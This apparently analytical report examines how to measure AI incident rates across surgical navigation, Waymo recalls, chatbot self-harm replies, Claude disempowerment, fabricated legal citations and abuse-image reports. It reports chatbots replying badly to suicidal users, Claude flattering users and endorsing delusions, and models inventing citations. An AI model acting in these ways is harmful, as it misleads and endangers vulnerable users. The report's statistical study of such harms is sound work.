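Reports per year rose about ninefold. In June 2022, a patient in Texas had a carotid artery injury and a stroke after an operation using TruDi, according to the AI Incident Database's *Acclarent TruDi Navigation System Was Alleged to Have Misguided Sinus Surgery*. The patient later sued, alleging that the AI had contributed to the injuries. Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* describes a similar lawsuit by a second stroke victim. According to one of the two suits, the product was "arguably safer" before the AI was added.

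Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, replied that an FDA report shows only that TruDi "was in use in a surgery where an adverse event took place". It said no credible evidence linked the AI to any injury. Reuters could not verify the lawsuits' claims and noted that FDA reports may be incomplete and are not meant to determine causes.

Integra is right about what a single report can prove. Whether a ninefold rise proves more depends on how many operations used TruDi and what share of problems people reported. If surgeons used the system three times as often each year after the update, and each problem was three times as likely to be reported (both figures are invented), there would be about 96 reports over four years, compared with the eight earlier ones, even with no change in safety.

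The injury figures are even weaker evidence because they start from a single case. If yearly use tripled and the true injury rate stayed the same, chance alone would produce a split at least as lopsided as one and ten about a third of the time.

None of this rules out a fault in the product, because a new algorithm that showed instruments in the wrong place would also produce a sharp rise in reports. Regulators should investigate a rise this large. FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall TruDi Navigation System* (2023) shows that the manufacturer began a recall in September 2023, but the recall alone is not evidence against the AI. To find out whether the AI caused harm, investigators would need the number of operations performed with each version of the software, and records of where the system showed the instruments when patients were injured.

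### Recalls of driverless cars

Waymo owns its whole fleet and updates the software remotely, so it can often finish a fix before filing the recall. Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* counts the construction-zone recall of June 2026 as the company's sixth. Earlier recalls in 2024 and 2025 followed collisions with objects including a towed pickup truck, a utility pole, and gates and chains. More recent recalls mostly concern cars misreading unusual road situations.

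Waymo describes two of the recalls in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), on flooded roads, and *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), on construction zones. The details of the latest two come from Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026) and Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

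| Recall | Vehicles | Fault | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 3,067 | Cars stopped or slowed for a school bus, then drove on while its lights were still flashing | Software update, finished 17 November 2025 |
| May 2026 | 3,791 | Cars slowed but did not stop for flooded lanes on faster roads | Limits on where and when cars drive; final fix in development at filing |
| June 2026 | 3,871 | Cars entered freeway construction zones and drove at speed | Software update, finished 29 June 2026 |
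| November 2026 | 4,488 | Cars entered closed freeway lanes and kept driving | No freeway driving; final fix in development |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Cars could fail to stay stopped for an officer directing traffic | Software update, finished 6 November 2026 |

The number of vehicles in a recall reflects the size of the fleet, not the number of failures. The school-bus recall covered 3,067 cars because they all ran the same software, although Waymo knew of only 12 related citations. The column adds up to 19,705 vehicles, from a fleet of fewer than 4,500, because it counts many vehicles more than once. As the fleet grows, each recall covers more vehicles even if the faults become rarer.

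Recalls per mile are a little more informative. Waymo had four recalls in the 170.7 million driverless miles it drove up to December 2025 (2.3 per 100 million miles) and two in the 100.6 million miles of the following six months (2.0 per 100 million). With so few recalls, the difference is not meaningful, but there is no sign of the steep fall one might expect if Waymo were running out of new faults to discover. Its service was still expanding into new conditions, including freeways.

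### Did the faults come back?

Recalls show more directly than yearly counts whether engineers are learning from faults. If engineers understand a fault and repair it, the same behaviour should stop. At least two of Waymo's faults continued or returned after a fix.

The school-bus fault began with a software update that reached most of Waymo's fleet in mid-September 2025 and changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. Waymo's cars are designed not to block buses and other priority vehicles. After the update, the software in some cars calculated that they were in a stopped school bus's way, so they moved on. Waymo's engineers found the problem in October and finished installing a fix on 17 November. The company said its cars now handled stopped school buses better than human drivers, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*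 (2025).

The school district in Austin, Texas, reported five more incidents in November after Waymo said it had updated its software. Education Week (2026) reported that the district had documented 23 incidents by January 2026. The district said they had continued after the December recall. In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix was adequate. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified came after the fix, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

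The fix did not end the behaviour, but it may have made it rarer. Based on Waymo's mileage figures, its cars drove roughly 28 million miles between mid-September and 17 November 2025, and another 121 million by the end of June 2026. If 60 percent of the incidents across both periods happened in the second, after the fix, the rate per mile fell by about 65 percent. The rate would have risen only if more than about 80 percent happened after the fix.

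NHTSA has not published the total number of incidents or the exact split before and after the fix, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). Miles are also a rough denominator, because cars meet few school buses at night or during holidays. The number of times a Waymo car met a stopped school bus would be a much better one. Waymo says it has had no school-bus citations since March 2026, which could mean that later updates worked, though a car is cited only if a camera or police officer catches it.

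The later incidents may also have had a different cause. A car might pass a school bus because its software classifies the bus as an obstruction, or because it fails to detect the stop arm. Fixing one fault would not fix the other. NHTSA is investigating what caused the later incidents and whether the fix was adequate.

The evidence on freeway closures is clearer. In April 2026, six Waymo cars drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had added measures to help its cars recognise and respond to closures. On 18 May, seven cars entered closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area by driving between the cones. Waymo restricted freeway driving again, updated the software in June and resumed service on 25 June. Between 1 October and 9 November, there were 11 more incidents in closed lanes.

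Two rounds of repairs therefore failed to stop the problem. The fleet grew by only 16 percent between the June and November recalls, so extra cars alone are unlikely to account for the later incidents. But Waymo hasn't published how many closed lanes its cars encountered, and the incidents were not independent. All 13 in the spring happened on three days. When every car runs the same software, one badly marked closure can cause several incidents in one night, so counts can jump without any change in the software.

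These failures are compatible with Waymo's steady or slightly falling injury-crash rate. Waymo reported no collisions from the school-bus fault or the autumn lane closures, and such situations make up a tiny part of its driving. But the failures suggest that Waymo's engineers learn more slowly from rare situations than from common ones, because rare situations give them fewer cases to study and fewer chances to check a repair.

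Waymo currently handles closed lanes by keeping its cars off freeways. This stops the incidents by removing the exposure, so their absence does not indicate whether the software has improved.

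## What chatbot developers' usage figures show

Chatbot developers are better placed than almost anyone to calculate an incident rate. They run every conversation, so they can count both how often people raise a dangerous subject and how often the chatbot replies badly. Everyone else must rely on the figures companies decide to release.

Two releases show different trends. In October 2025 OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, reported that bad replies had become much rarer in conversations about suicide and self-harm. In January 2026 a team led from Anthropic, which makes Claude, published a study of conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. In one of the study's samples, these conversations had become more common over the previous year.

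### Counting rare conversations

Developers can't read millions of conversations a day, so they use classifiers, which are programs that sort text into categories. Many classifiers are language models. One classifier might flag users who show signs of suicidal thinking, which measures exposure. Another might sort the chatbot's replies into acceptable and unacceptable, which measures harm. People then label a sample by hand to check how often the classifier's labels match their own.

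This works less well for rare events. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) compares the problem to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. For a classifier, this can mean low precision, which is the share of flagged conversations that really belong in a category. Recall is the share of that category the classifier finds.

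Suppose that 1,500 of a million users (0.15 percent) show signs of suicidal intent, and a classifier finds 90 percent of them. It also wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 of the other users, until an update cuts that to 1 in 2,000 (the figures are invented):

| | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Users correctly flagged | 1,350 | 1,350 |
| Users wrongly flagged | about 1,000 | about 500 |
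| Share of all users flagged | 0.23% | 0.18% |

The reported rate falls by about a fifth, although the users haven't changed. Even when the error is constant, false alarms hide part of any real change. If the number of users at risk halved and nobody updated the classifier, the share flagged would fall by only 29 percent.

An analyst who knows both error rates can correct for them. OpenAI does not give the rates in its announcement, but it warns that small differences in measurement can have a large effect on its numbers.

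Usage figures can also miss harmful conversations. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* explains that some content got past ChatGPT's safeguards because a classifier underestimated how serious it was. If a company counts harm with the same classifier that triggers its safeguards, its statistics will leave out the conversations that the safeguards missed.

### OpenAI's figures on suicide and self-harm

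OpenAI estimated that about 0.15 percent of ChatGPT users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. About 0.05 percent of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thinking. ChatGPT had roughly 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.15 percent is about 1.2 million people a week.

That number measures exposure. It does not show that ChatGPT caused or worsened anyone's distress, because people think about suicide whether or not they use a chatbot. Estimating harm also requires knowing how ChatGPT replied.

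OpenAI published three comparisons involving replies from the October 2025 update of GPT-5, the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI counts a reply as undesired if it does not fully follow the company's guidelines, so the term covers much more than replies that encourage self-harm.

| Evidence | Compared with | Undesired replies |
|---|---|---|
| Automated test on more than 1,000 difficult conversations | Previous version of GPT-5 | Fell from 23% to 9% |
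| Clinicians' ratings of 630 replies in difficult conversations | GPT-4o, an older model | 52% fewer |
| Estimate from real conversations | GPT-5 as of August 2025 | 65% lower rate |

OpenAI chose test conversations likely to produce bad replies and cautions that the error rates do not represent average use. This choice may also exaggerate the improvement. If the company picked conversations because an earlier model had handled them badly, a new model would tend to look better even if it made just as many mistakes elsewhere.

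The estimate from real conversations doesn't have that problem, and its 65 percent reduction is close to the 61 percent found in the automated test. The evidence that ChatGPT's replies improved between August and October 2025 is therefore fairly good, although it all comes from OpenAI.

The change from GPT-4o to GPT-5 is much less clear. In the clinicians' ratings, GPT-4o gave about 2.1 times as many undesired replies as the updated GPT-5. In the automated test, the previous GPT-5 gave about 2.6 times as many. The two exercises used different conversations and judges, so one can't safely combine these ratios to conclude that the previous GPT-5 was slightly worse than GPT-4o. The clinicians also agreed with one another only 71 to 77 percent of the time about whether a reply was acceptable.

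### An estimate for the United States

Mengesha and colleagues used OpenAI's figures to estimate how often chatbots encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicidal thinking or self-harm among American users. They worked in three steps:

1. They estimated the number of Americans using any chatbot each week. They started from ChatGPT's worldwide users, assumed that 18 percent were American, and scaled up for other chatbots using ChatGPT's share of web traffic. The result rose from about 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025.
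2. They assumed that 0.15 percent of those users had a relevant conversation each week.
3. They assumed that the chatbot replied badly in 60 percent of relevant conversations up to July 2025, 20 percent in August and September, and 8 percent from October to December. They based these shares on OpenAI's results for successive models.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant conversations | 4 million | 12 million | ×3 |
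| Conversations with a bad reply | 2.4 million | 4 million | ×1.7 |
| Share with a bad reply | 60% | 33% | −44% |

By these figures, harm per relevant conversation fell sharply while total harm grew by about 70 percent. The researchers put 59 percent of the weight on Mitigating (rising use with a falling rate), 32 percent on Unclassifiable and 10 percent on Escalating.

When the formula is applied to these estimates, the rate falls in about 82 percent of simulated cases and rises in about 14 percent. Because the cases differ in direction, the method then lowers the weight on every category and moves the difference to Unclassifiable. The 32 percent therefore does not mean there is a one-in-three chance that the rate stayed the same.

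The researchers calculated harm by multiplying exposure by an assumed share, but the simulation also gives the two separate margins of error, as if they had been measured independently. If their count of users is 30 percent too high, both totals are 30 percent too high and the rate is unaffected. The rate fell from 60 to 33 percent because they assumed 60 percent for all of 2024 and lower shares for the last five months of 2025. The estimate therefore adds little evidence about the rate beyond OpenAI's own tests, and mainly shows how growing use affects the total.

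### Which assumptions matter

The 60 percent figure is the most doubtful because it comes from difficult test conversations, and OpenAI says the results do not represent ordinary conversations. If the tests exaggerated equally for older and newer models, the totals would be too high but the trend would still be correct. If newer models improved more on difficult conversations than on ordinary ones, the trend would be wrong too.

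Mengesha and colleagues also had no data for models before GPT-4o, so they extended the 60 percent figure back to January 2024. Their estimate doesn't reflect any improvement or decline during the first 18 months.

The researchers applied the 0.15 percent figure to all 24 months, which affects the estimated growth in total harm but not the fall in the rate. OpenAI published the figure only once, in October 2025, and people's use of ChatGPT has changed. *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (Rijo, 2026) reports that practical advice has become the largest category, at 28.1 percent of requests. If personal conversations also became more common, the share of users discussing suicide may have been lower in 2024. At 0.10 percent for that year, chatbots would have replied badly in 1.6 million conversations instead of 2.4 million, and total harm would have grown 2.5-fold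 in 2025.

The researchers also allow only one relevant conversation per user per week. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) shows that people use ChatGPT more often over time and that its user base has become more global. More frequent use would cause the researchers to underestimate the growth in exposure, while a shrinking American share of users would cause them to overestimate it.

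The largest gap may be in data on other companies' products. As of May 2026, Google had not released comparable figures for Gemini, the second most popular chatbot. Character.AI, on which people talk to invented personalities, had about 45 million monthly users in 2025. It is popular with teenagers, who feature in most of the widely reported suicide cases. ChatGPT's record may be a poor guide to a product designed to agree with its users. ChatGPT's share of users also fell during the period, so any error from using its record as a guide to other products affects the 2025 estimate more than the 2024 one.

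News-based counts would not have been a better guide. An automated search of the AIID for the same kind of harm found records covering 2 harms in 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025. Two records that each summarised many cases account for almost the whole increase. One of them concerned OpenAI's own statement about how many users showed signs of suicidal thinking, which was counted as thousands of harms. After the researchers removed summaries and duplicates, AIM had one individual case in 2024 and three in 2025.

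### The rise and fall within 2025

The yearly totals also hide a change of direction. Mengesha and colleagues do not give monthly figures for bad replies, but these can be calculated by multiplying their inputs. The rows for January, July and September 2025 are less certain because their user numbers are interpolated between known dates.

| Month | US weekly chatbot users | Relevant conversations a month | Share with a bad reply | Conversations with a bad reply |
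|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | 34 million | 0.22 million | 60% | 0.13 million |
| January 2025 | about 77 million | 0.5 million | 60% | 0.3 million |
| July 2025 | about 160 million | 1.0 million | 60% | 0.6 million |
| September 2025 | about 190 million | 1.2 million | 20% | 0.25 million |
| December 2025 | 243 million | 1.6 million | 8% | 0.13 million |

On these inputs, monthly harm rose almost fivefold in 18 months, then fell back to its starting level by the end of 2025. About four-fifths of the bad replies in 2025 came in the first seven months. Someone who read only the yearly totals would conclude that harm was still growing at the end of the year.

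The choice of period therefore affects the answer. If the number of users and the share of bad replies had both stayed at their December 2025 levels, 2026 would have about 1.5 million bad conversations, fewer than either of the previous two years, and the same method would show total harm falling steeply.

However, the rise and fall both follow from the researchers' assumptions. Estimated harm rises until July because the number of users grows while the assumed share of bad replies stays at 60 percent. It then falls because the researchers assume a lower share once OpenAI releases a new model. The share in real conversations probably changed less abruptly, since some people kept using older models and other companies did not update their chatbots on the same dates.

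The size of the fall also depends on which of OpenAI's comparisons one uses. The researchers' shares imply that bad replies became 7.5 times rarer between GPT-4o and the updated GPT-5, while the clinicians found them only about 2.1 times rarer. If the share of bad replies started at 60 percent and fell by the clinicians' factor, it would be 29 percent in December, or about 0.46 million bad conversations that month. That is still below the July peak, but 3.4 times as many as in January 2024.

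I am more confident that harm fell after August than that it returned to its earlier level. Real conversations and tests both support the improvement from August to October, but the evidence for the earlier change from 60 to 20 percent is much weaker.

### Disempowerment in Claude conversations

OpenAI's figures concern a danger that its engineers had identified and were trying to reduce. Anthropic's study, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), concerns disempowerment, which is broader and harder to define. *Who's in Charge?* examines 1,499,397 conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. It defines people as disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentic, or their actions conflict with their own values.

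A transcript rarely shows what someone truly values, so the researchers mostly measured disempowerment potential, the risk that a conversation would disempower the user. Reality distortion potential is severe if, for example, Claude confirms a user's delusion about a government plot. Value judgement distortion potential is severe when a user systematically leaves moral questions to Claude. Action distortion potential is severe when a user hands over many personal decisions, such as what to write to a partner. In the report's terms, most of these conversations are closer to hazards than to incidents.

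A small model first discarded conversations with little relevance, such as most requests for help with code. It kept 110,233, or 7.35 percent. A more capable model then rated each of them from none to severe. Anthropic's summary gives the resulting rates:

| Potential for | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgement distortion | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
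| Action distortion | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

The rates varied widely by subject. About 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with under 1 percent of those about software development. A shift from coding to personal advice could therefore raise Claude's average rate even if the rate for each subject stayed the same.

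Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that harm had actually happened, and found evidence of reality distortion in 0.048 percent of conversations, or about 1 in 2,100. Some users had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators after Claude endorsed their theories. In another 0.018 percent, users had acted on Claude's advice and then expressed regret, often after sending a message that Claude had drafted. These are the study's closest figures to an incident rate, but they are probably too low, because people who regret a decision may never return to the conversation to mention it.

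The classifiers were reasonably accurate for common categories, but the check was small. One person rated 50 conversations on seven scales. The model's ratings matched that person's exactly in 74 percent of cases and were within one level in 96 percent. The initial filter wrongly discarded about 12 percent of conversations with moderate or severe potential.

The severe rates need much greater accuracy than such a check can establish. The model rated about 1,140 conversations as having severe reality distortion potential. If it had wrongly given that rating to 1 percent of the 110,233 conversations it assessed, errors alone would have produced about 1,100 such ratings. A sample of 50 is too small to detect an error that rare. The researchers say their results are not high-precision estimates.

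### Did disempowerment become more common?

One week of data can't show a trend, and Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations only for a limited time. It keeps conversations longer if users rated them with a thumbs up or thumbs down, so the researchers sampled more than 500,000 of these from the last quarter of 2024 to the last quarter of 2025.

The share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose over the period, with a sharp increase around June 2025, but stayed below 10 percent. Signs of actual disempowerment also rose in the summer but declined at the end of the period.

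Sharma and colleagues consider several explanations:

- **Different subjects.** Users talked more about high-risk subjects. But the rate also rose within those subjects, so this cannot be the whole explanation.
- **Different users or more openness.** More users appeared vulnerable. The researchers could not tell whether vulnerable people had become more likely to give feedback or users had become more willing to discuss their problems.
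- **Fewer ordinary complaints.** As Claude made fewer basic mistakes, users had less reason to rate those conversations, so the remaining sample contained a larger share of disempowering ones.
- **New models.** The increase began around the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. But it continued gradually for months, which a new release alone would not explain.

Fewer complaints could raise the share of rated conversations that are disempowering, even if the number of disempowering conversations stays the same. In an invented example, users rate 1,000 conversations, of which 40 are disempowering and 500 are complaints about basic mistakes. If better models halve those complaints, 40 out of 750 conversations are disempowering, and the rate rises from 4 to 5.3 percent. The same thing can happen within each subject, so the researchers' comparison within high-risk subjects does not rule out this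 effect.

The study's initial filter kept about 22 percent of rated conversations, compared with 7 percent of ordinary ones, which is another sign that rated conversations are unusual. A rise among conversations that people chose to rate is therefore weak evidence that Claude became more harmful per use overall, but it is a good reason to measure ordinary conversations repeatedly.

Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential. Ratings were lower when users had acted on the advice and regretted it, but people who had adopted false beliefs still gave higher ratings than average. Unlike most drivers after a crash, someone whose false belief Claude has confirmed may not realize anything went wrong and may even think Claude was unusually helpful. Few such people will report an incident, which makes it harder to learn from experience.

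A company that trained its model to maximise user approval could therefore make this behaviour more common. Sharma and colleagues tested one of the systems that Anthropic uses to score replies during training, using 360 artificial conversations designed to elicit disempowering answers from Claude. Choosing the highest-scoring replies neither reduced nor substantially increased the share of disempowering ones. Anthropic says that sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree with users, has declined from one generation of Claude to the next. Even if a model becomes less sycophantic, people may bring it more decisions on which flattery could do harm.

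### What the companies choose to publish

OpenAI released its self-harm figures in an announcement about how much its replies had improved. A company can wait until a trend is favourable before publishing it, or publish only the measures on which it does well. There is less reason to suspect this of Anthropic's study, because it reports an unwelcome trend. But the study gives a rate without the total number of Claude conversations, so outsiders cannot calculate whether total harm rose or fell.

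Outsiders also cannot check the ratings against the original conversations, which companies have good reason to keep private. Even company staff can review only a small part of them. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that could not keep up with the disturbing content it was supposed to review.

Definitions are also likely to change. OpenAI says its methods will develop and later figures may not be comparable with earlier ones. NHTSA similarly changed its crash-reporting threshold, but its rules are public and apply to every company. A chatbot developer that revises its classifier could avoid a break in the series by running the old and new versions on the same conversations for a while and publishing both results.

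Product changes also make rates harder to compare over time. In August 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, a version for users aged 13 to 17 with stronger restrictions on content about suicide and self-harm (Fortune, 2026). If teenagers move to that version, the rate on the standard version may change because its users are older. A fair comparison with 2025 would have to combine figures from both versions.

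Outside tests provide some check on the company's account. *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that the American non-profit Common Sense Media found failures in five key areas. *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) covers a report on failures of the parental alerts and OpenAI's first report on how teenagers use its products. Such tests can show that a safeguard fails under certain conditions, but not how often it fails in normal use.

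Even a perfect count of bad replies would not show how many people were injured or died, because people may ignore a bad reply or come to harm after a good one. If bad replies fell by 65 percent, suicides linked to chatbots could fall by more or less than that, depending on which replies improved and who received them. To estimate the effect on deaths, researchers would need to connect conversations with what later happened to the people involved, which raises serious privacy problems.

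A more achievable step would be for companies to apply the same published definitions to a random sample of ordinary conversations every month. Sharma and colleagues have released their classification instructions so that other developers can do this. If companies delay, they may delete old conversations before anyone can measure how often those conversations caused harm.

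## Court, crime and survey records

Courts, hotlines, police and regulators record many harms that chatbot developers never publish. But a judge who finds an invented case in a brief can't tell how many other people used AI that week and filed sound briefs. These records usually show how many harms were reported, but not how much people used AI. Surveys can measure both, though few have included the right questions for long enough to show a trend.

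### Invented citations in court

Chatbots sometimes invent court decisions, with plausible names and page numbers, and people cite them in court filings without checking. Lawyers call these inventions hallucinations. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that the French legal researcher Damien Charlotin began a public database of them in April 2025.

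Charlotin counts court decisions, not filings. He includes a decision if the court discusses AI use in more than a passing reference and finds or implies that a party relied on invented material. He also includes some decisions in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. A decision about nine fake cases counts the same as one about a single fake case. The legal data company Vaquill (2026) found that only 116 of the 587 American entries involving lawyers recorded a professional sanction.

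The database has grown fast. It held 712 decisions in late December 2025, about 90 percent of them written that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). It held 1,398 in early May 2026, 2,184 on 10 October and 2,334 by 23 November.

Editors at two legal research companies attach a warning to any decision that discusses a suspected fake, so each company has its own count. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports that in early June Lexis had 889 such decisions and Westlaw had 797, while Charlotin had 1,058 for the United States. The three counts are roughly similar, but they include only cases in which somebody got caught and the court wrote about it.

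The number of recorded British cases has grown from a much lower base. The barrister Matthew Lee knew of two or three in February 2025, and his tracker had 100 entries by October 2026. Lee (2026), *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, cautions that the entries include suspected and disputed cases and that some judgments may account for more than one entry. He had expected better technology to have largely solved the problem by then.

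### Dividing by filings, or by lawyers who use AI

More litigation can't explain the growth. *The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) analysed about 2.8 million American federal civil cases, excluding prisoners' petitions. New cases averaged 36,697 per quarter before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and 37,765 after it, a rise of only 2.9 percent.

The mix of people filing cases changed far more. Cases brought by people without a lawyer rose by 55 percent, from 4,152 to 6,423 a quarter. They account for 885 of the 1,492 American entries in Charlotin's database, so exposure grew fastest in the group that produces most of the recorded errors. The increase accelerated after ChatGPT became available, but Cohen-Sasson does not claim that AI caused it.

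The recorded cases appear to be rare relative to total court filings. Charlotin lists 462 decisions worldwide for the first quarter of 2026. About 215 of these came from US federal courts, if the US and federal shares were the same as usual. That is roughly one for every 175 new federal civil cases, and each case can involve dozens of filings. Charlotin told Robert that he doesn't think there are "that many cases, all things considered".

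A better denominator would be the number of filings that people prepared with AI. Cohen-Sasson estimated something close to this from the writing style of 12,842 complaints (the documents that open a lawsuit) filed by people without lawyers. He set a threshold using complaints written before ChatGPT. Among later complaints that did not use a court's standard form, the share above the threshold was 13.9 percentage points higher than expected from the earlier baseline.

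That estimate covers only the opening complaints in two categories of federal case, while many false citations appear in later motions and briefs. It also misses people who rewrote what a chatbot gave them. The complaints that looked AI-written contained more citations than the others, so each had more chances for error. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) found in *Who Checks the Citations?* that newer ChatGPT models also put more citations in each document. The share of filings with an invented case could therefore rise even while the share of citations that are invented falls.

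Surveys give a rough idea of how many lawyers use AI. The table compares Vaquill's counts of American cases involving lawyers with two such surveys. The 2026 pace is the 361 cases recorded by 10 October, extrapolated to a full year.

| | Earlier | Later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| US cases involving lawyers | 14 (2024) | 207 (2025) | ×15 |
| Legal professionals using general-purpose AI for work | 31% | nearly 70% | ×2.3 |
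| US cases involving lawyers, yearly pace | 207 (2025) | about 466 (2026) | ×2.3 |
| Law-firm attorneys using AI at least three times a week | 27% (2025) | 47% (2026) | ×1.7 |

The second row comes from the legal software company 8am, as reported by the ABA Journal. 8am surveyed more than 1,300 people in September and October 2025, according to LawSites' *AI Adoption Among Legal Professionals Has More Than Doubled in a Year* (2026). The last row comes from Law360's *What Attorneys Really Think About AI* (2026).

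Based on the first two rows, recorded cases per AI-using lawyer rose more than sixfold in a year. The risk of using AI in a filing probably did not rise that much. The surveys measure how many people use AI, not how much they use it, so a lawyer who went from one query a month to fifty a day counts once in both years. Charlotin also started collecting cases in April 2025, so he had to find the 2024 cases after the fact and probably missed more of them.

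Judges were also checking filings more closely by then. According to *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025), American judges have issued more than 100 orders on AI in filings, ranging from bans to disclosure requirements. Some court-ordered payments cover the other side's legal fees, which gives opponents a reason to check citations too. An invented case was much more likely to be noticed and end up in a judge's order in 2025 than in 2023.

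The last two rows imply that recorded cases per frequent user rose by about 30 percent from 2025 to 2026. A modest increase in detection or in use per lawyer would be enough to explain that rise. The records therefore show that total recorded harm grew up to the start of 2026, but not whether each use of AI became riskier.

### Did the cases peak in early 2026?

In February 2026 the Fifth Circuit (2026), a federal appeals court, wrote that the problem "shows no sign of abating". The database now suggests that the problem began to ease soon afterwards. Robert reports 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth up to 23 November. Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better AI models and tools.

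Some of that fall is probably a reporting artifact, because Charlotin keeps finding older decisions. The four figures add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 of the 2,334 cases from before 2026. The whole database held only 712 cases at the end of December 2025, so the count for those earlier years grew by about a third in the following eleven months.

Cases from the first quarter of 2026 were also slow to appear in the database. In early May it held 1,398 cases, including many decided in April. It now lists about 1,406 decided by the end of March alone. Charlotin gave the third-quarter figure less than eight weeks after the quarter ended, and only 23 percent more cases would bring it level with the first quarter. The fourth-quarter pace is much lower, at about 200 cases for a full quarter, but cases from those weeks have had the least time to be added.

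If AI use kept growing, a flat count would mean fewer cases per AI-assisted filing. Suppose AI-assisted filings rose by 30 percent between the first and third quarters (an invented figure). For the rate to have stayed the same, the third quarter would need about 600 cases, 60 percent more than it has now. That would take far more late additions than the database has had before. The number of recorded cases per AI-assisted filing therefore probably fell during 2026, even if the total did not.

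It is unclear whether better models caused the fall. Liu and colleagues gave the same 92 drafting tasks to eight versions of ChatGPT. Early versions invented about 25 percent of their citations, a mid-2024 version 1.23 percent, and GPT-5.1, from late 2025, 6.57 percent. More recent models may have improved again. A Russian news report by Губайловский, *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*, describes a Stanford study in which the newest models almost never invented references.

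The database can't answer the question, because courts seldom learn which model a lawyer used. Of the 587 American entries involving lawyers, 466 list the AI tool only as "Implied" or "Unidentified". New rules are another possible cause. In May 2026, for example, Florida's Supreme Court began requiring filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and are accurate.

Judges may also have lost interest in the subject. Charlotin includes a decision only if the court gives AI more than a passing reference. If judges come to treat fake citations as routine and mention them only in passing, the count will fall even if people file just as many.

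The errors may be getting harder to spot. Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, counted 933 matters, out of 2,203 in the database, in which someone cited a real authority for something it does not support. A search is enough to show that a case doesn't exist, but someone has to read a real case to discover that it has been misrepresented. If better models misrepresent real cases instead of inventing them, a smaller share of errors will be reported and the count will exaggerate the improvement.

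Automated checking would help, but it isn't reliable enough to audit every filing. Liu and colleagues planted errors in excerpts from legal briefs and asked GPT-5, with search tools, to find them. It found 84 percent of the errors, but its overall score implies that only about 41 percent of its warnings were correct. In ordinary filings, where errors are rarer than in the test, an even larger share of the warnings would be false alarms.

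*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers, so its results do not depend on complaints. It found that the share of references citing nonexistent work rose sharply after AI writing tools spread, with a conservative estimate of 146,932 such references in 2025 alone. Moderators and journals caught only a fraction of them. However, AI-assisted writing also became more common over the same years, so the share of AI-assisted references that were invented could have been falling throughout.

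### Child-abuse images

In the United States, technology companies report suspected child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC). Reports to NCMEC involving generative AI rose from about 4,700 in 2023 to 67,000 in 2024 and more than a million in 2025.

Most of the 2025 jump came from Amazon. Bloomberg News reported in January 2026 that the company had submitted the vast majority of that year's reports after scanning data it had gathered to train AI models. Such a report shows that a training set contained an illegal image, which may be many years old, but not that anyone used AI to make one.

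Removing Amazon's reports would give a better series, but "vast majority" is too vague to show how many would remain. The remainder could be above or below the 2024 total, depending on Amazon's exact share. If Amazon accounted for 90 percent of a million reports, the remaining 100,000 would be about 50 percent more than the 2024 total, while at 95 percent the remaining 50,000 would be 25 percent fewer.

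The scanning is worthwhile because it can keep abuse images out of training data, but it also means that the hotline's total grows when a company becomes more careful. Reports of images that people made with AI would be more informative if NCMEC separated them from training-data finds and companies disclosed how much material they had scanned. Nobody knows how many abusive images people generate on their own computers, where no company is watching. We cannot yet tell from these reports whether the harm per use of image generators is rising or falling.

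### Fraud complaints

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received about 880,000 complaints in 2023 and 860,000 in 2024. Reported losses rose from $12.5 billion to $16.6 billion, so the average loss per complaint went up by 36 percent.

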